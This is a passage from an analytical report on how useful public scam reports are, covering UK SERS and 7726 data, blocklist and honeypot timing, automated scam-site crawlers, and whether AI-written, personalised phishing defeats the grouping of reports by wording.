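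A warning can still protect people who have not yet clicked. If a mailing goes to 1,000 people and 4% would click without intervention, the average in Verizon's 2018 data, there are 40 potential victims. Verizon says only that "most" clickers click within 65 minutes, so the table shows results for both 50% and 90%. The calculation assumes that the same fraction of the remaining potential victims click each minute, and that a block makes every later click harmless.

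| Time until the block takes effect | Saved, if half would click within 65 minutes | Saved, if 90% would click within 65 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 38 of 40 | 34 of 40 |
| 30 minutes | 29 of 40 | 14 of 40 |
| 1 hour | 21 of 40 | 5 of 40 |
| 4 hours | 3 of 40 | 0 of 40 |

If the first report comes after 28 minutes and software blocks the link at once, the block saves between 14 and about 30 of the 40. If a staff member takes half an hour to check the report first, the block saves between 5 and about 22. At the ETH Zurich rates, reports would come much sooner. A mailing to 1,000 people should produce about nine in the first five minutes, so raising the threshold from one report to nine would delay the block by at most five minutes, less time than most manual checks take. With 100 recipients, nine is almost all the reports expected, and waiting for the ninth could take many hours.

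Blocking can also help some people who have already clicked. In the university campaigns that Hydari and colleagues analysed, 12.5% of recipients clicked, but only 3.0% entered their login details in the campaigns that asked for them. The drop was smaller in the ETH Zurich study, where dangerous actions, such as entering a password or enabling a file's macros (small programs inside a document), amounted to 73% of clicks. That figure is somewhat inflated because the company could not see who merely opened an attachment, so it counted a click only when someone enabled the macros. If someone has already given away a password, an alarm an hour later can still prompt the employer to reset it before the criminal uses it. A customer who has sent money needs the bank to stop or recover the payment.

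## What do the public's reports to national services achieve?

People who receive a scam at home have no employer's security team to tell, so governments and phone networks collect reports from the public. Britain's two main services are the Suspicious Email Reporting Service (SERS) for emails and 7726 for texts and calls. Their published figures show how many reports people send, but it is harder to work out how much fraud those reports prevent.

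### From a forwarded email to a takedown

The British government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) launched SERS with the City of London Police in April 2020. Anyone can forward a suspicious email to it. In 2022, more than 96% of reports arrived by email, according to the NCSC's *Active Cyber Defence*, a yearly summary of its defence services. The rest came through a web form or a button in Microsoft's email software.

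SERS passes reports to Netcraft, the security company that carries out takedowns for the NCSC. If Netcraft finds a link to a malicious site, it asks the hosting company to remove the site. According to a guide from the NCSC (2020), the takedown service also adds the site to the safe-browsing lists that modern browsers check. A browser can then block the page even if the hosting company is slow to act.

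Both steps need a web address. If an email only asks the reader to phone a number, Netcraft has no site to remove. The NCSC can also take down scam email addresses, according to its *Phishing* page, but that doesn't block the phone number.

As with reports to APWG, some forwarded emails never reach SERS. Report Fraud's *How to report suspicious messages, calls and websites*, a police guide for the public, warns that people may get an error message when they forward an email. If the email contains one link, the guide tells them not to resend it, since it may already be known spam. That saves work, but the NCSC doesn't learn how many people the scam reached. If the email contains several links, the guide suggests sending each one separately, which is a lot of work for someone who has lost nothing.

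### More reports, fewer removals

By autumn 2026, the public had sent SERS more than 58 million reports. These had led to the removal of over 256,000 scams and 454,800 web addresses, according to the Cyber Security Centre for the Isle of Man, which publishes the British totals beside its own. There are fewer scams than addresses because one scam can use several addresses. SERS had received about 227 reports for each scam removed.

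The yield used to be much higher. The table compares the newest totals with earlier ones from a 2021 government answer (reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media & Sport*), Wrotham Parish Council's *Don't get hooked* (2025), and the NCSC.

| Date | Reports | Scams removed | Web addresses removed | Reports per scam added since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
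| 2021 | 6.5 million | 50,500 | 97,500 | 129 (since launch) |
| April 2025 | 41 million | 217,000 | 393,395 | 207 |
| November 2025 | 48 million | 237,000 | 422,000 | 350 |
| Autumn 2026 | 58 million | 256,000 | 454,800 | 526 |

The totals are rounded ("more than 48 million", for example), so the figure of 526 reports per scam could be anything from 450 to about 610, and the previous period's 350 could be anything from about 290 to 420. These ranges don't overlap, so rounding can't explain the fall in yield. Over shorter periods, however, rounding makes the calculation useless. Cayton Parish Council's *55 Million Suspicious Emails Reported* (2026) gives 55.7 million reports and 250,000 scams for June 2026. That works out at 383 reports per scam between June and the autumn, but the true number could be anywhere from 310 to 660.

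People may be forwarding more harmless mail than before, but that can't be the whole explanation. Suppose only 18% of the emails reported to SERS were malicious, the same share as among the real emails that staff reported in the ETH Zurich experiment. The 526 reports for every scam removed would still include about 95 of malicious emails. Most of those 95 must be duplicates, reports of sites that were already gone, or reports of scams with no site to remove.

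Duplicates are certainly common, since a scam that reaches millions of people can draw thousands of reports and needs only one takedown. But if people were merely sending more duplicates, the number of removals would have stayed the same, and it has dropped. The NCSC credits SERS reports with removing 40,000 scam campaigns in 2022, about 3,300 a month. Since November 2025, the average has been about 1,900 a month. Meanwhile, reports have risen from about 590,000 a month to a million. (Jacques (2024), in *Public urged to be 'extra vigilant' as 32 million phishing emails reported*, gives a higher total for 2022, equal to 670,000 a month, but the trend is the same.)

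Scammers may be running fewer, larger campaigns, which would explain both changes. They may also be using fewer links. Or automated searches may now find sites sooner, so that a site is often gone by the time anyone forwards the email.

The share of takedowns that come from SERS has not fallen, as it should have if automated searches were taking over. In 2022, SERS reports led to the removal of 72,000 web addresses, or 3% of the 2.4 million that the NCSC's takedown service removed. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the SERS total rose by about 43,000 addresses to 436,000, according to an archived copy of the NCSC's *Phishing* page. That increase is between 3% and 4% of the 1.2 million takedowns from all sources that Netcraft's *A Decade of Proactive Protection* (2026) reports for the most recent year.

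This comparison is rough because Netcraft doesn't say whether it counts single addresses or whole campaigns, and the mix of sites it removes may have changed. Its total also includes many things that the public could never report, such as hidden control panels on hacked web servers and the machines that control malware. SERS therefore probably accounts for more than 3% or 4% of the takedowns of ordinary email scams. How much SERS adds depends on whether automated systems would soon have found the same sites without it.

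### How fast the sites come down

In the first two months of SERS, 10% of scams were taken down within an hour of being reported and 40% within a day, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC: One Million Phishing Messages Reported in Two Months*. By 2022, the average for sites reported to SERS was under six hours, according to the NCSC. Netcraft now removes more than half of phishing addresses within an hour, a figure that covers addresses from all sources.

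Takedowns have evidently become faster, although these figures measure different things. An average of six hours could mean that most sites came down in an hour or two while a few lasted for days. Only the 2020 figures clearly count from the time of the report, and even those leave out the delay before someone reported the site.

Taking a site down after six hours is too slow for a scam that arrives in a single burst, because even a takedown after four hours saved almost nobody in the calculation based on Verizon's click times. Takedowns are more useful against slow campaigns, or when the site also attracts victims through adverts and searches.

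Fast takedowns may also deter scammers. In 2022, fake cryptocurrency investment sites stayed up for a median of one hour, compared with about 56 hours for a group of other threats including phishing pages and fake shops. Takedowns of the cryptocurrency sites fell by 459,000 that year, and the NCSC suggests that criminals may have moved to scams with a better return. But cryptocurrency prices also fell sharply in 2022, which would have made the lure less attractive anyway.

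### Reporting texts and calls to 7726

People can forward suspicious texts for free to 7726, which spells SPAM on a phone keypad. The network then replies to ask for the sender's number. To report a call, a person texts "Call" followed by the caller's number. The network can investigate and block the sender. Networks in Canada and New Zealand also use 7726.

Reporting a text by forwarding it is fiddly. Report Fraud tells iPhone users to copy the sender's number, hold down the message, choose "More", forward it, wait for the reply and paste in the number. Google and Apple have therefore built one-tap reporting into their messaging apps, which can send the text and the sender's number to the phone network together.

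*An Overview of 7726 User Reports* (Agarwal, Suarez-Tangil and Vasek, 2025) is the first study of what people report to 7726. It covers all 1,349,039 reports that one major British phone network received between March and July 2024. About 129,000 were about calls, and 17,000 gave only a web address. The other 1.2 million were about 530,555 different texts.

That is an average of only 2.3 reports per distinct text over four months. A system that grouped exact copies and waited for three reports would have missed many of the scams or caught them late. Grouping by sender works better. In an average week, people reported about 34,000 different texts but only 11,800 different senders. But only about 42,000 of the 67,000 weekly reports seem to have included the sender's details, perhaps because many people who forward a text never answer the network's follow-up question. If so, one-tap reporting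 would make grouping much easier.

### What people report by text

Agarwal and colleagues first used keywords to pick out one-time passcodes and obvious marketing, such as texts that offer a way to opt out. They then used GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, to find the remaining spam. They checked links on VirusTotal and treated a link as malicious if one scanner flagged it, whereas Park and colleagues required four. GPT-4o then sorted the scams into types.

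The researchers labelled 384 random texts by hand to check the automatic labels. The automatic labels scored 91% for passcodes and 88% for spam on F1, a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. In a separate check on 384 scam texts, the labels scored 89% for well-known types of scam and 80% for new types.

| Category | Texts with a link | Texts without a link | Share of all texts |
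|---|---|---|---|
| Scam | 46,635 | 167,024 | 40% |
| Spam | 164,826 | 21,499 | 35% |
| One-time passcode | 0 | 7,143 | 1% |
| Unknown | 123,428 | 0 | 23% |

More than a third of the texts were spam or passcodes, which are a nuisance to the people who check reports but no danger to the public. Some people may report them by accident, because the "delete" and "delete and report" buttons sit side by side on the phone. The network had connected Google's one-tap reporting at the time but not Apple's. The results don't separate one-tap reports from forwarded ones, so they can't show whether easier reporting brought in more mistakes.

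Agarwal and colleagues found that 78% of the scam texts contained no link. They suggest that phone networks have become good at blocking texts with bad links, or that scammers have moved away from links. Both explanations are plausible, but the method also pushes the figure up. A text with a link that no scanner flagged went into the "unknown" category, while a text without a link counted as a scam unless it looked like spam or a passcode. If every unknown text were a scam, the share of scam texts without links would be 50%, and lower still if some of the link-free texts were innocent messages from strangers.

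Even if 50% of these scam texts had a link, a service that can only remove websites could do nothing about the other half. The most common type, at 16% of the total, was the "wrong number" text. The scammer pretends to have texted the wrong person, hopes for a friendly reply, and may lead the victim into an investment scam. Three quarters of the fake bank texts also had no link. Many mentioned a payment the recipient had never made and gave a number to call. By contrast, 87% of fake delivery texts had a link.

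Scammers who rely on conversation have the most to gain from AI, but Agarwal and colleagues didn't test whether a person or an AI model wrote any of the texts.

VirusTotal flagged 45% of the distinct web addresses that people reported. Many of the other 55% came from ordinary marketing, so that share does not measure how often people reported fraud before the scanners detected it.

### How long reported numbers and websites last

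The researchers also checked weekly whether 78,906 of the phone numbers behind the scam texts were still in service. They lasted a median of 48 days, with about 75% active after two weeks and 36% after ten weeks. Numbers used for "Hi Mum" scams, in which the scammer poses as the victim's child, lasted a median of 29 days. An earlier study of texts caught by filters found a median of 14 days for the same scam, so numbers that get past the filters seem to last about twice as long.

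These figures don't prove that the networks were slow, even though 92% of the numbers were British. A number can stay in service after the scammer has stopped using it, and a network might block its texts without disconnecting it. The study doesn't record when the network acted on each report, so it can't show whether more reports get a number shut down sooner.

Agarwal and colleagues found that the web domains in the scam texts appeared in internet records for a median of 118 days. This may be consistent with takedowns that take hours, because a domain can remain in those records after its fake page has gone. Scammers also re-register old names, which can lengthen the recorded period, and one delivery-themed domain first appeared in 2014.

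The evidence on reporting delay is weaker. Most reports arrived between 10 a.m. and 9 p.m., and an earlier study found that scammers chatted with "Hi Mum" victims between 10 a.m. and 3 p.m. Agarwal and colleagues infer from this overlap that people report without much delay. But they had no record of when each text arrived, and people who report a text the next day will also mostly do so in the daytime. On weekdays, half of the reports came after about 4 p.m., which would also fit a delay of several hours.

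### What the phone networks do with the reports

According to Computer Weekly's *Nearly quarter of a million malicious websites reported and removed*, 54,000 text scams had been removed through 7726 by 2023. The article mistakenly gives 7726, the number for reporting scam texts, as the count of reports, so it can't be used to calculate a yield like the one for SERS.

The Home Office (2026) announced on 25 November 2026 that government and phone networks had together blocked over a billion scam calls and messages in the past year. Virgin Media O2 was using AI to block three million scam calls a week on the O2 network, and still asked customers to report suspicious activity to 7726. The network in the 7726 study received roughly 3.5 million text reports a year, so filters handle far more messages than people report. But a single report can lead to a new rule that blocks thousands of texts.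 The Home Office doesn't say how many blocks began with a public report.

Reports are probably most valuable to the mobile networks for messages their filters can't check. Apple's iMessage and RCS, a newer form of texting, bypass those filters by sending encrypted messages over the internet. Agarwal and colleagues found 875 email addresses that had sent fake delivery texts, a sign that scammers had used iMessage.

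### Too many places to report

SERS and 7726 handle only some kinds of suspicious contact. Report Fraud lists nine kinds, with different instructions for each. Its instructions are to report fake adverts to the Advertising Standards Authority, scam letters to Royal Mail, WhatsApp messages to WhatsApp and landline calls to the landline provider.

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, also collects reports. *HMRC gets almost 300,000 phishing reports in two years* (Horton, 2025) gives 148,909 phishing reports for 2023 and 38,012 for the first half of 2025. Reports to SERS grew over the same period. Scammers may be impersonating HMRC less often, or people may have started sending the same emails to SERS instead. Anyone who saw only HMRC's figures could mistake a change in where people report for a fall in fraud.

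An obscure service can get almost no reports. In November 2025, HMRC launched an email address for reporting suspicious activity on social media, and it had received three referrals by July 2026, according to Professional Adviser's *HMRC social media scam report email used just three times* (2026). In SERS's first weeks, by contrast, a mention on a popular television programme about money brought in over 10,000 additional reports in a day, as the NCSC announced at the time. A national service can't treat a jump in its total as a sign of a new campaign, because the cause may be publicity. This is another reason to count each kind of report separately.

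### Smaller national services

Switzerland's cyber security agency, the NCSC, received about 554,000 phishing reports in 2023 and identified 10,007 phishing websites from them, according to its *Anti-Phishing Report 2023* (2024). That is about 55 reports per website, compared with about 99 per web address for the British service in 2022. The two ratios are not quite equivalent because the Swiss figure counts websites identified rather than removed.

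The Swiss service could have fewer reports per site because Switzerland is small, rather than because the service is better run. If the same share of people report a scam everywhere, a campaign that reaches a whole country draws more duplicate reports in a large country than in a small one.

Besides helping to remove websites, reports from the public can reveal that a criminal has taken over somebody's account. Residents of the Isle of Man, a self-governing island between Britain and Ireland, sent 6,423 emails to the island's reporting service in the year to March 2026, according to the Cyber Security Centre for the Isle of Man's *Annual Cyber Threat Update* (2026). The centre passes the emails on to the British NCSC but also analyses them itself. It confirmed 88 account takeovers, and nearly 300 suspected cases came in through the reporting service. It detected most of these incidents from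 forwarded emails rather than from victims' complaints.

Criminals often used the stolen accounts to ask everyone in the owner's address book for gift cards. These messages came from a real person's address and needed no fake website, so a takedown service could do nothing about them. But when a friend or local business forwards one to the centre, the sender's address shows whose account the criminal is using. The centre then has a chance to warn the owner, and to warn the other people in the address book before they buy the cards.

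## Do reports find new scams before automated systems do?

A fair test needs a set of confirmed scams that both people and software had a chance to find, along with the times when each scam started and when people and software first detected it. Few studies have all of this, and the times are hard to define. A phishing site becomes dangerous when the scammer sends the first message linking to it, which may be weeks after registering the address. Detection should mean reaching the threshold for an alarm, which may take more than one complaint or honeypot call.

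### Two biases in the data

Reports cover only the scams that filters let through. Suppose scammers launch 1,000 campaigns and filters block 900 of them from the first message. People report 60 of the other 100, and the filters start blocking 40 of those a day later. A researcher who has only the reports will conclude that people always detect scams first, although filters did so for 900 of the 1,000. Reports to 7726 have this bias because, as Agarwal and colleagues point out, they concern texts that got past the phone network's filters. A filter's log has the opposite bias, since it leaves out every scam the filter never recognised.

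Many automated systems also depend on reports. Phone networks use 7726 reports to update their filters, and *Building a Collaborative Phone Blacklisting System with Local Differential Privacy* (2020) notes that commercial call-blocking apps rely mostly on user complaints. *Towards Measuring the Effectiveness of Telephony Blacklists* (Pandit, Perdisci and colleagues, 2018) found that one of these apps, YouMail, seemed to mark a number as spam after a single complaint to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Such apps block numbers that people have already reported, so testing whether complaints find scams before the apps do would largely compare complaints with themselves.

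### How long blocklists take to list a phishing site

*Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* (Lim, Mok and colleagues, 2025) studied 690,502 phishing domains. A domain is the part of a web address that its owner registers, such as example.com. The median domain appeared on a blocklist 42 days after registration. The median was 16 days for domains that scammers seemed to have registered for phishing, and 86 days for the rest, which the researchers treated as hacked legitimate sites.

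Workplace reports and blocklists were timed from different events, so the roughly thousandfold difference between their delays doesn't show how much faster people are. In the workplace trial by Rozema and Davis, the median report came 21 minutes after the email arrived, while the blocklist delay was counted from when somebody registered the domain. If a scammer leaves a new domain idle for 16 days and a blocklist catches it a minute after the first message goes out, the blocklist study counts a delay of 16 days.

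Measuring the delay from registration makes even less sense for hacked sites, whose owners may have registered them years before the attack. This may be why domains imitating Microsoft took a median of 440 days to reach a blocklist, while those imitating the US Postal Service took 1.4 days. The researchers classed 47% of the Microsoft domains as hacked, compared with 10% of the postal ones.

Lim and colleagues also measured how long other blocklists took to list a domain after it had appeared on APWG's.

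| Blocklist | Domains collected | Median delay after APWG |
|---|---|---|
| PhishStats | 57,299 | 2.3 days |
| Malware-filter | 24,300 | 3.7 days |
| OpenPhish | 26,127 | 4.1 days |
| PhishTank | 1,695 | 4.4 days |
| Phishing.Database | 236 | 64.4 days |
| phishunt.io | 66,743 | 930.8 days |

Their method almost guaranteed their conclusion that APWG is consistently the earliest. They started from domains that APWG had already listed, and they had collected APWG's list since July 2021 but the other six only since the end of May 2024. A median delay of 931 days means that APWG had listed the typical phishunt.io domain between November 2021 and April 2022. Phishunt.io may have listed it then too, but the researchers only began recording its entries more than two years later.

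PhishTank and OpenPhish are easier to compare, because the researchers collected both over the same five months. Volunteers submit suspicious sites to PhishTank and vote on them, while OpenPhish finds sites automatically. Their median delays are almost identical, which gives no sign that people or software were faster. However, OpenPhish had 15 times as many domains, and the two medians don't come from the same set of sites. APWG's list can't show which was faster either, because it includes reports from the public as well as its members.

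The number of victims before a scam is detected would be a more useful measure than the number of days. Lim and colleagues cite earlier research in which 75% of phishing victims had visited the phishing page before blocklists detected it.

### Searching for scam sites before anyone reports them

An automated system can look for scams before a message reaches anyone. Almost every new website needs a security certificate, and a public log lists certificates as companies issue them. In *ReDence*, Kaur, Horáček and colleagues (2026) built a program that follows this log and investigates each new site as a cautious shopper might. One language model plans the investigation and interprets the pages, and another makes routine choices, such as which button to press. The program can fill in forms with made-up details and search the web for the company's name.

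One site offered a free backpack for completing a survey. ReDence found that the site's countdown restarted when it reached zero and that the names of the "winners" led nowhere. After entering a false name and address, ReDence reached a page asking for a credit card. A filter that checked only the first page would have missed most of this.

Between 1 and 28 October 2026, ReDence processed 21.7 million domains, of which 552,809 had a working website. It flagged 4,054 sites, and the researchers confirmed 4,042 of them as scams. They also checked 2,000 of the sites it had classified as harmless and found one scam. At that rate, it would have missed about 270 scams, but one missed scam is too few for a firm estimate, and the true number could be as high as 1,500.

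At discovery, Google Safe Browsing flagged 16.3% of the 4,042 sites, Microsoft SmartScreen 15.2%, Malwarebytes Browser Guard 16.0% and Norton Safe Web 20.1%. Together they flagged 27.5%, including 61.2% of the sites that steal passwords but only 17.4% of the others, such as fake shops and fake investment platforms. A site that only takes payments has few of the features that a filter trained to look for false login pages can detect.

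These figures show how much existing protection misses, but they don't show that it was late. A site may get its certificate before the scammer has contacted anybody, and a blocklist that added the site the next day might still have protected every target. The study has no launch times. It also compares software with other software, so it doesn't show how many of the 4,042 sites people had already reported.

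A rough comparison with public reports is still possible because Kaur and colleagues took their test sites from Scam Tracker, where consumers report scams to the Better Business Bureau, an American non-profit. From 2,726 reports made over about five weeks in the summer of 2026, they confirmed 1,551 scam websites, or 46 a day. ReDence found 144 a day. The gap suggests that one small research group can now find new scam sites at least as quickly as a well-known reporting service supplies them. It doesn't prove that automated search finds more than the public does, because Scam Tracker is only one of many places to report a scam and the researchers may not have used every report.

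ReDence also learned from reports, since its training data included 728 scam sites that consumers had reported to Scam Tracker, covering seven kinds of scam. In the test it did almost as well on five kinds that were not in its training data, so it didn't need new reports for each new scam. It might do worse on scams that are very different from its training examples.

The researchers reported all 4,042 sites, with detailed evidence, to the four protection services and to the companies hosting the sites. A week later, each service flagged between 31% and 46% of the sites. The services might have found many of these anyway, but they confirmed that the researchers' reports had helped in 412 cases. Depending on the service, the median wait for a warning was 20 to 32 hours for sites imitating banks and 71 to 109 hours for fake shops.

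### Scam calls

Honeypots make automated detection of phone scams much easier to study because they record the time of each call, which a complaint may not. In *Phoneypot*, Gupta, Srinivasan and colleagues (2017) found complaints that gave no exact time, only a remark such as "calls for hours". The FTC data that Pandit and colleagues obtained gave the time of the complaint but not of the call. The complaint time is enough to measure when a warning could have begun, but not how long the person waited before complaining.

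Pandit and colleagues compared calls to a honeypot of about 58,000 phone numbers with complaints on public forums between February and June 2016. Of the callers' numbers that appeared in both, 35% reached the honeypot before anybody complained, 20% appeared in both on the same day, and the other 45% appeared in complaints first.

By contrast, *Characterizing Robocalls with Multiple Vantage Points* (2024) compared two honeypots with millions of complaints to the FTC and found that, for most phone numbers in both sources, the honeypots recorded a call before the FTC received a complaint. The two results may not conflict, because the honeypots differed and so did the kinds of report. People can post on a forum in seconds, while Pandit and colleagues suspect that many complain to a government agency only after several calls.

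Honeypots often detect scam calls before anyone reports them, partly because few people complain. According to figures collected in *Robocalls* (Altwlkany, Merćep and colleagues, 2026), Americans received an average of 2.56 billion robocalls (automated calls with a recorded or artificial voice) a month in 2025, and sent the FTC about 1.6 million complaints over the whole year. That is about one complaint for every 19,000 calls. If a scammer dials at random from 400 million numbers, of which 58,000 are decoys, the scammer will reach a decoy after about 6,900 calls on average. At these rates, the honeypot will receive a call before anyone complains about three times in four, even if people complain immediately.

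The complaint rate for scams is probably higher than this, because many robocalls are lawful and merely annoying. If the scammer calls only 1,000 people, the honeypot has about a 13% chance of receiving at least one call. If the phone numbers come from a stolen customer list, that chance is close to zero.

The timing comparison also covers only a small share of numbers, because few appear in both honeypot records and complaints. Over about four months, 4% of the numbers that called the newer of the two honeypots in the 2024 study also appeared in FTC complaints, and those made up 8% of the numbers that people complained about. Over more than four years, 10% of the numbers that called the older honeypot appeared in FTC complaints. A blocklist built from complaints could have stopped at most 21% of calls to the older honeypot and 12% of calls to the newer one. Those limits assume that each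 complaint came before the calls, which it usually didn't.

Blocklists built from a honeypot's own records did better at protecting the same honeypot, with limits of 43% and 55%. But when the researchers applied one honeypot's list to the other, the limit fell to between 10% and 16%. Being first to record a number therefore helps little if the scammer calls the next group of people from a different one. *Who's Calling?*, by Prasad, Bouma-Sims and colleagues, reports that most robocall campaigns rarely reuse numbers.

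A better test would compare whether complaints or honeypots picked up each campaign first, whatever number it used. The 2024 study grouped honeypot calls by the sound of their recordings, which works even when the caller's number changes. FTC complaints contain no recordings, only a number, a date and a broad subject. The most common subject for the shared numbers was "Other". So the researchers could match campaigns between the two honeypots but not between a honeypot and the complaints.

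### Scams that only one side finds

In the 2016 data, a free-cruise scam appeared in both the honeypot's recordings and the forum complaints. Fake tax demands and tech-support calls appeared almost entirely in the complaints, while a scam selling business listings on Google appeared in the honeypot. Pandit and colleagues think this is because many of the honeypot's numbers had once belonged to businesses. A honeypot picks up scams aimed at the previous owners of its numbers, so a warning system that relied on this one would have mostly missed two scams that were seriously affecting ordinary households.

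Callers can also avoid honeypots. In the 2024 study, one recorded voice asked for the business owner and hung up after six seconds of silence. A honeypot that played replies kept callers talking and captured 2,325 numbers that victims were meant to call back, compared with 247 for one that only said "Hello". A language model could keep a caller talking for much longer, but scammers can also use one to test whether they have reached a real person.

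Tech-support scams also reach people through web pages that show a false virus warning and a phone number. For *Dial One for Scam* (2016), researchers built a program that automatically visited web pages to look for these scams. It found 1,581 phone numbers in eight months. The best complaint website listed only 19.9% of them, and all the websites and apps the researchers checked listed 27.4% between them.

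On each of the two best complaint sites, the crawler had found more than a quarter of the listed numbers before the first complaint, with an average lead of 44 days. People may have been first for nearly three quarters of the numbers that both found, although the crawler found far more numbers overall.

Domain blocklists did no better than the complaint sites. They listed 108 of the 1,524 scam domains that the crawler found, and only 16 of those by the day it found them. The results are ten years old, and browsers and phone apps have changed a lot since. Still, they show that comparing speed only on scams found by both the crawler and the complaint sites can be misleading, because most of the scams never appeared in the complaints.

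Altwlkany and colleagues have since built a honeypot with more than 100,000 phone numbers across 65 countries, and it recorded 8.7 million calls in nine months. They found the problem far worse in the United States than elsewhere, so the American results above may not apply well to other countries. They did not test whether the honeypot detected calls before people complained.

### Texts and social media posts

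Some people who receive a scam text post a screenshot of it online to warn others. *Canary in Twitter Mine* (2023) presents CrowdCanary, a system that searched Twitter for such posts in English and Japanese, using words like "phishing" and "scam". Antivirus software later detected 31,960 (90.2%) of the web addresses CrowdCanary collected. Most of the posts came from people who were not security experts, and these posts contained many addresses that the experts had not shared.

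This is good evidence that public posts can be accurate. The word "later" suggests that the posts also came first, but the 90.2% doesn't show how many addresses the antivirus companies had already detected when somebody posted them, or how long they took to detect the rest. The remaining 9.8%, around 3,500 addresses, could be false alarms or scams that the software never caught. These addresses matter most for judging whether people add anything to automated detection, but the antivirus results alone can't show which are scams.

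*Evaluating the effectiveness of Phishing Reports on Twitter* (2021) found that posts had fewer false alarms than the blocklists PhishTank and OpenPhish, and tended to give more information about each site. When the impersonated company replied to a post, the site came down quickly. Of the sites whose posts drew no response, nearly 31% were still active a week later, and they were detected by fewer antivirus products than sites on the two blocklists were. People had found these scams early enough, but nobody who could block them was paying attention.

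Both studies used Twitter before it became X, and the company has since started charging for the bulk access to posts that this kind of search requires.

There is less evidence for texts that people report privately. The 7726 data don't include arrival times or show when the network's filters first blocked a similar text. *Short Message Service (SMS) Phishing Attacks and Defenses* (Pritom, Sanjari and colleagues, 2026), a review of 119 papers, found that public collections of scam texts are often too small, too uniform and too short in timespan to test defences over the long term.

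For emails forwarded to SERS, the most direct measure would be the share of reported web addresses that were new to Netcraft. That share can't be calculated from the totals of reports and removals.

### Detecting a scam on the phone itself

Software that checks a call before the phone rings has very little information and must work quickly. *(Blind) Users Really Do Heed Aural Telephone Scam Warnings* (2024) points out that any check on the caller delays the call. One way around this is to let software answer first. *Fighting Voice Spam with a Virtual Assistant Prototype* (2020) describes an assistant that handles incoming calls and keeps unwanted ones from reaching the user. It is meant to work even when the caller shows a false number, which blocklists fail to catch.

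Newer phones can also analyse a conversation while it is happening, a feature Google introduced on its Pixel phones in late 2024. A model on the phone checks for signs of a scam, such as a supposed bank employee asking the customer to move money urgently, and warns the user during the call. In principle, this could protect the first target of a campaign, which pooled reports cannot do. It could also detect scams that have no link and come from a number nobody has used before.

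However, the phone has no information about whether the user really has a grandson in trouble or has been expecting a call from the bank. It also checks every call, so even a low rate of false alarms could produce more warnings about honest callers than about scammers. If one call in 1,000 is a scam, and the software catches 90% of scams but wrongly flags 1% of honest calls, about 11 of every 12 warnings will be false. Users who learn to ignore the warnings will no longer be protected by them.

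A warning that stays on one phone also does not protect the next person the scammer calls. If the user reports the call, or lets the phone report it, the warning can help reveal a campaign. On-device detection could therefore increase the number of useful reports rather than replace them, especially by prompting reports from people who would not have noticed the scam themselves.

### Where people still have an advantage

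People without personal context can do worse than software at recognizing scams. Two trained researchers, given up to two minutes per site, correctly identified only 37 of 60 scam websites, while ReDence found 98% of the scam sites in its full test. But someone who paid for shoes that never arrived, or who got a text from a "daughter" with a new number while their real daughter was at home with them, has evidence that no scan of the website or text could provide.

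Context gives people who report scams the biggest advantage when a scam depends on a relationship or conversation, since the first message may contain nothing suspicious. It helps least with fake websites, because software can find thousands of them and examine each in under a minute. The table shows whether reports or automated systems probably find new scams first on each channel, along with the closest available evidence to a direct comparison.

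| Channel | Closest test | Who probably detects new scams first | What the test lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | Lain and colleagues' 252 real campaigns | Unclear; people catch some that filters partly miss | When the filter first blocked each campaign |
| Websites | Kaur and colleagues; Lim and colleagues | Software, if it searches new sites | Launch times, and public reports of the same sites |
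| Robocalls | *Characterizing Robocalls with Multiple Vantage Points* | Honeypots, for calls made in bulk | A way to match complaints with recordings |
| Calls from a live scammer | None of the studies above | People, unless the phone analyses the call | Detection times from phones |
| Texts | Agarwal and colleagues | Unclear; people for texts without links | Arrival times and filter records |
| Public social media posts | *Canary in Twitter Mine* | Unclear, though the posts are mostly accurate | When antivirus software first detected each address |

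Phone networks are best placed to test this properly for texts. A network can log when it carried the first copy of a text, when its filter first blocked a copy and when a customer first reported one. To avoid favouring the filter or the reports, it would have to start with scams from both the filter's log and customer reports, then add a random sample of delivered texts to estimate how many scams both had missed.

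## Do pooled reports still work when AI makes every message different?

Counting reports of the same text is useful only if the scammer sends that text to many people. A language model can write a different message for each recipient at almost no cost. This could weaken crowd reporting, because reports of one campaign might no longer match and the messages might be convincing enough that fewer people report them.

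The seriousness of the first problem depends on what a reporting service compares. It can group reports by exact text, similar wording, similar meaning, shared infrastructure (such as a website or phone number) or shared method. Scammers can change the exact text most easily and the method least easily.

### Matching by wording

Software can match identical messages almost instantly and rarely joins two unrelated campaigns by mistake, but it misses the match if each message has a different name or order number. Exact matching was already of limited use, since Park and colleagues still had 76% of their reported phishing emails after removing the identical and incomplete ones.

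Matching by similar wording allows for small changes. A common measure is Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of different words that two texts share by the number of different words in the two texts combined:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The result is 0 if the texts have no words in common and 1 if they use exactly the same ones. For example, "Your library book is due back on Friday" and "Your library book is due back on Monday" share seven words and contain nine distinct words in total, so their similarity is 7/9, or 0.78. A system that groups messages with a similarity above 0.5 would put them together. If the library rewords the second message as "Please return the novel you borrowed by Friday", it shares only "Friday" with the first, and the similarity drops to 1/15, or 0.07.

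Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh (2026), in *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, measured how much AI-written phishing emails can vary. They used five language models to write 17,916 emails based on the public Instagram posts of 200 people, but did not send them. Emails written for the same person had a mean Jaccard similarity of 0.20 to 0.23, depending on the model. If two emails each contain 100 distinct words and have a similarity of 0.2, they share about 33 words, many of which will be ordinary ones like "the" and "your". A system that required a similarity of 0.5 would not group an average pair of these emails.

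These low scores reflect differences in story as well as wording. The researchers asked for seven types of attack, including fake offers and romantic approaches, and five types of personal detail, so two emails to the same person often told different stories. In a real campaign, scammers might send thousands of people the same story, and those messages would have more words in common. The researchers did not test whether a reporting service could group reports of these emails. The study is good evidence that grouping by wording can fail, but it doesn't show how often it would fail in a real campaign.

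Lowering the required similarity would catch more reworded messages but also more genuine ones. *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails* (Eskandarian, Rabbani and colleagues, 2026) compared phishing with legitimate email using TF-IDF, which gives more weight to words that are rare in the whole collection. AI-written phishing was closer to legitimate email than older phishing was. However, the researchers had used real emails to guide the AI, which may have increased the resemblance.

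### Matching by meaning

Software can also turn each message into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that messages with similar meanings get similar lists. The two library reminders should then have similar embeddings despite their different wording.

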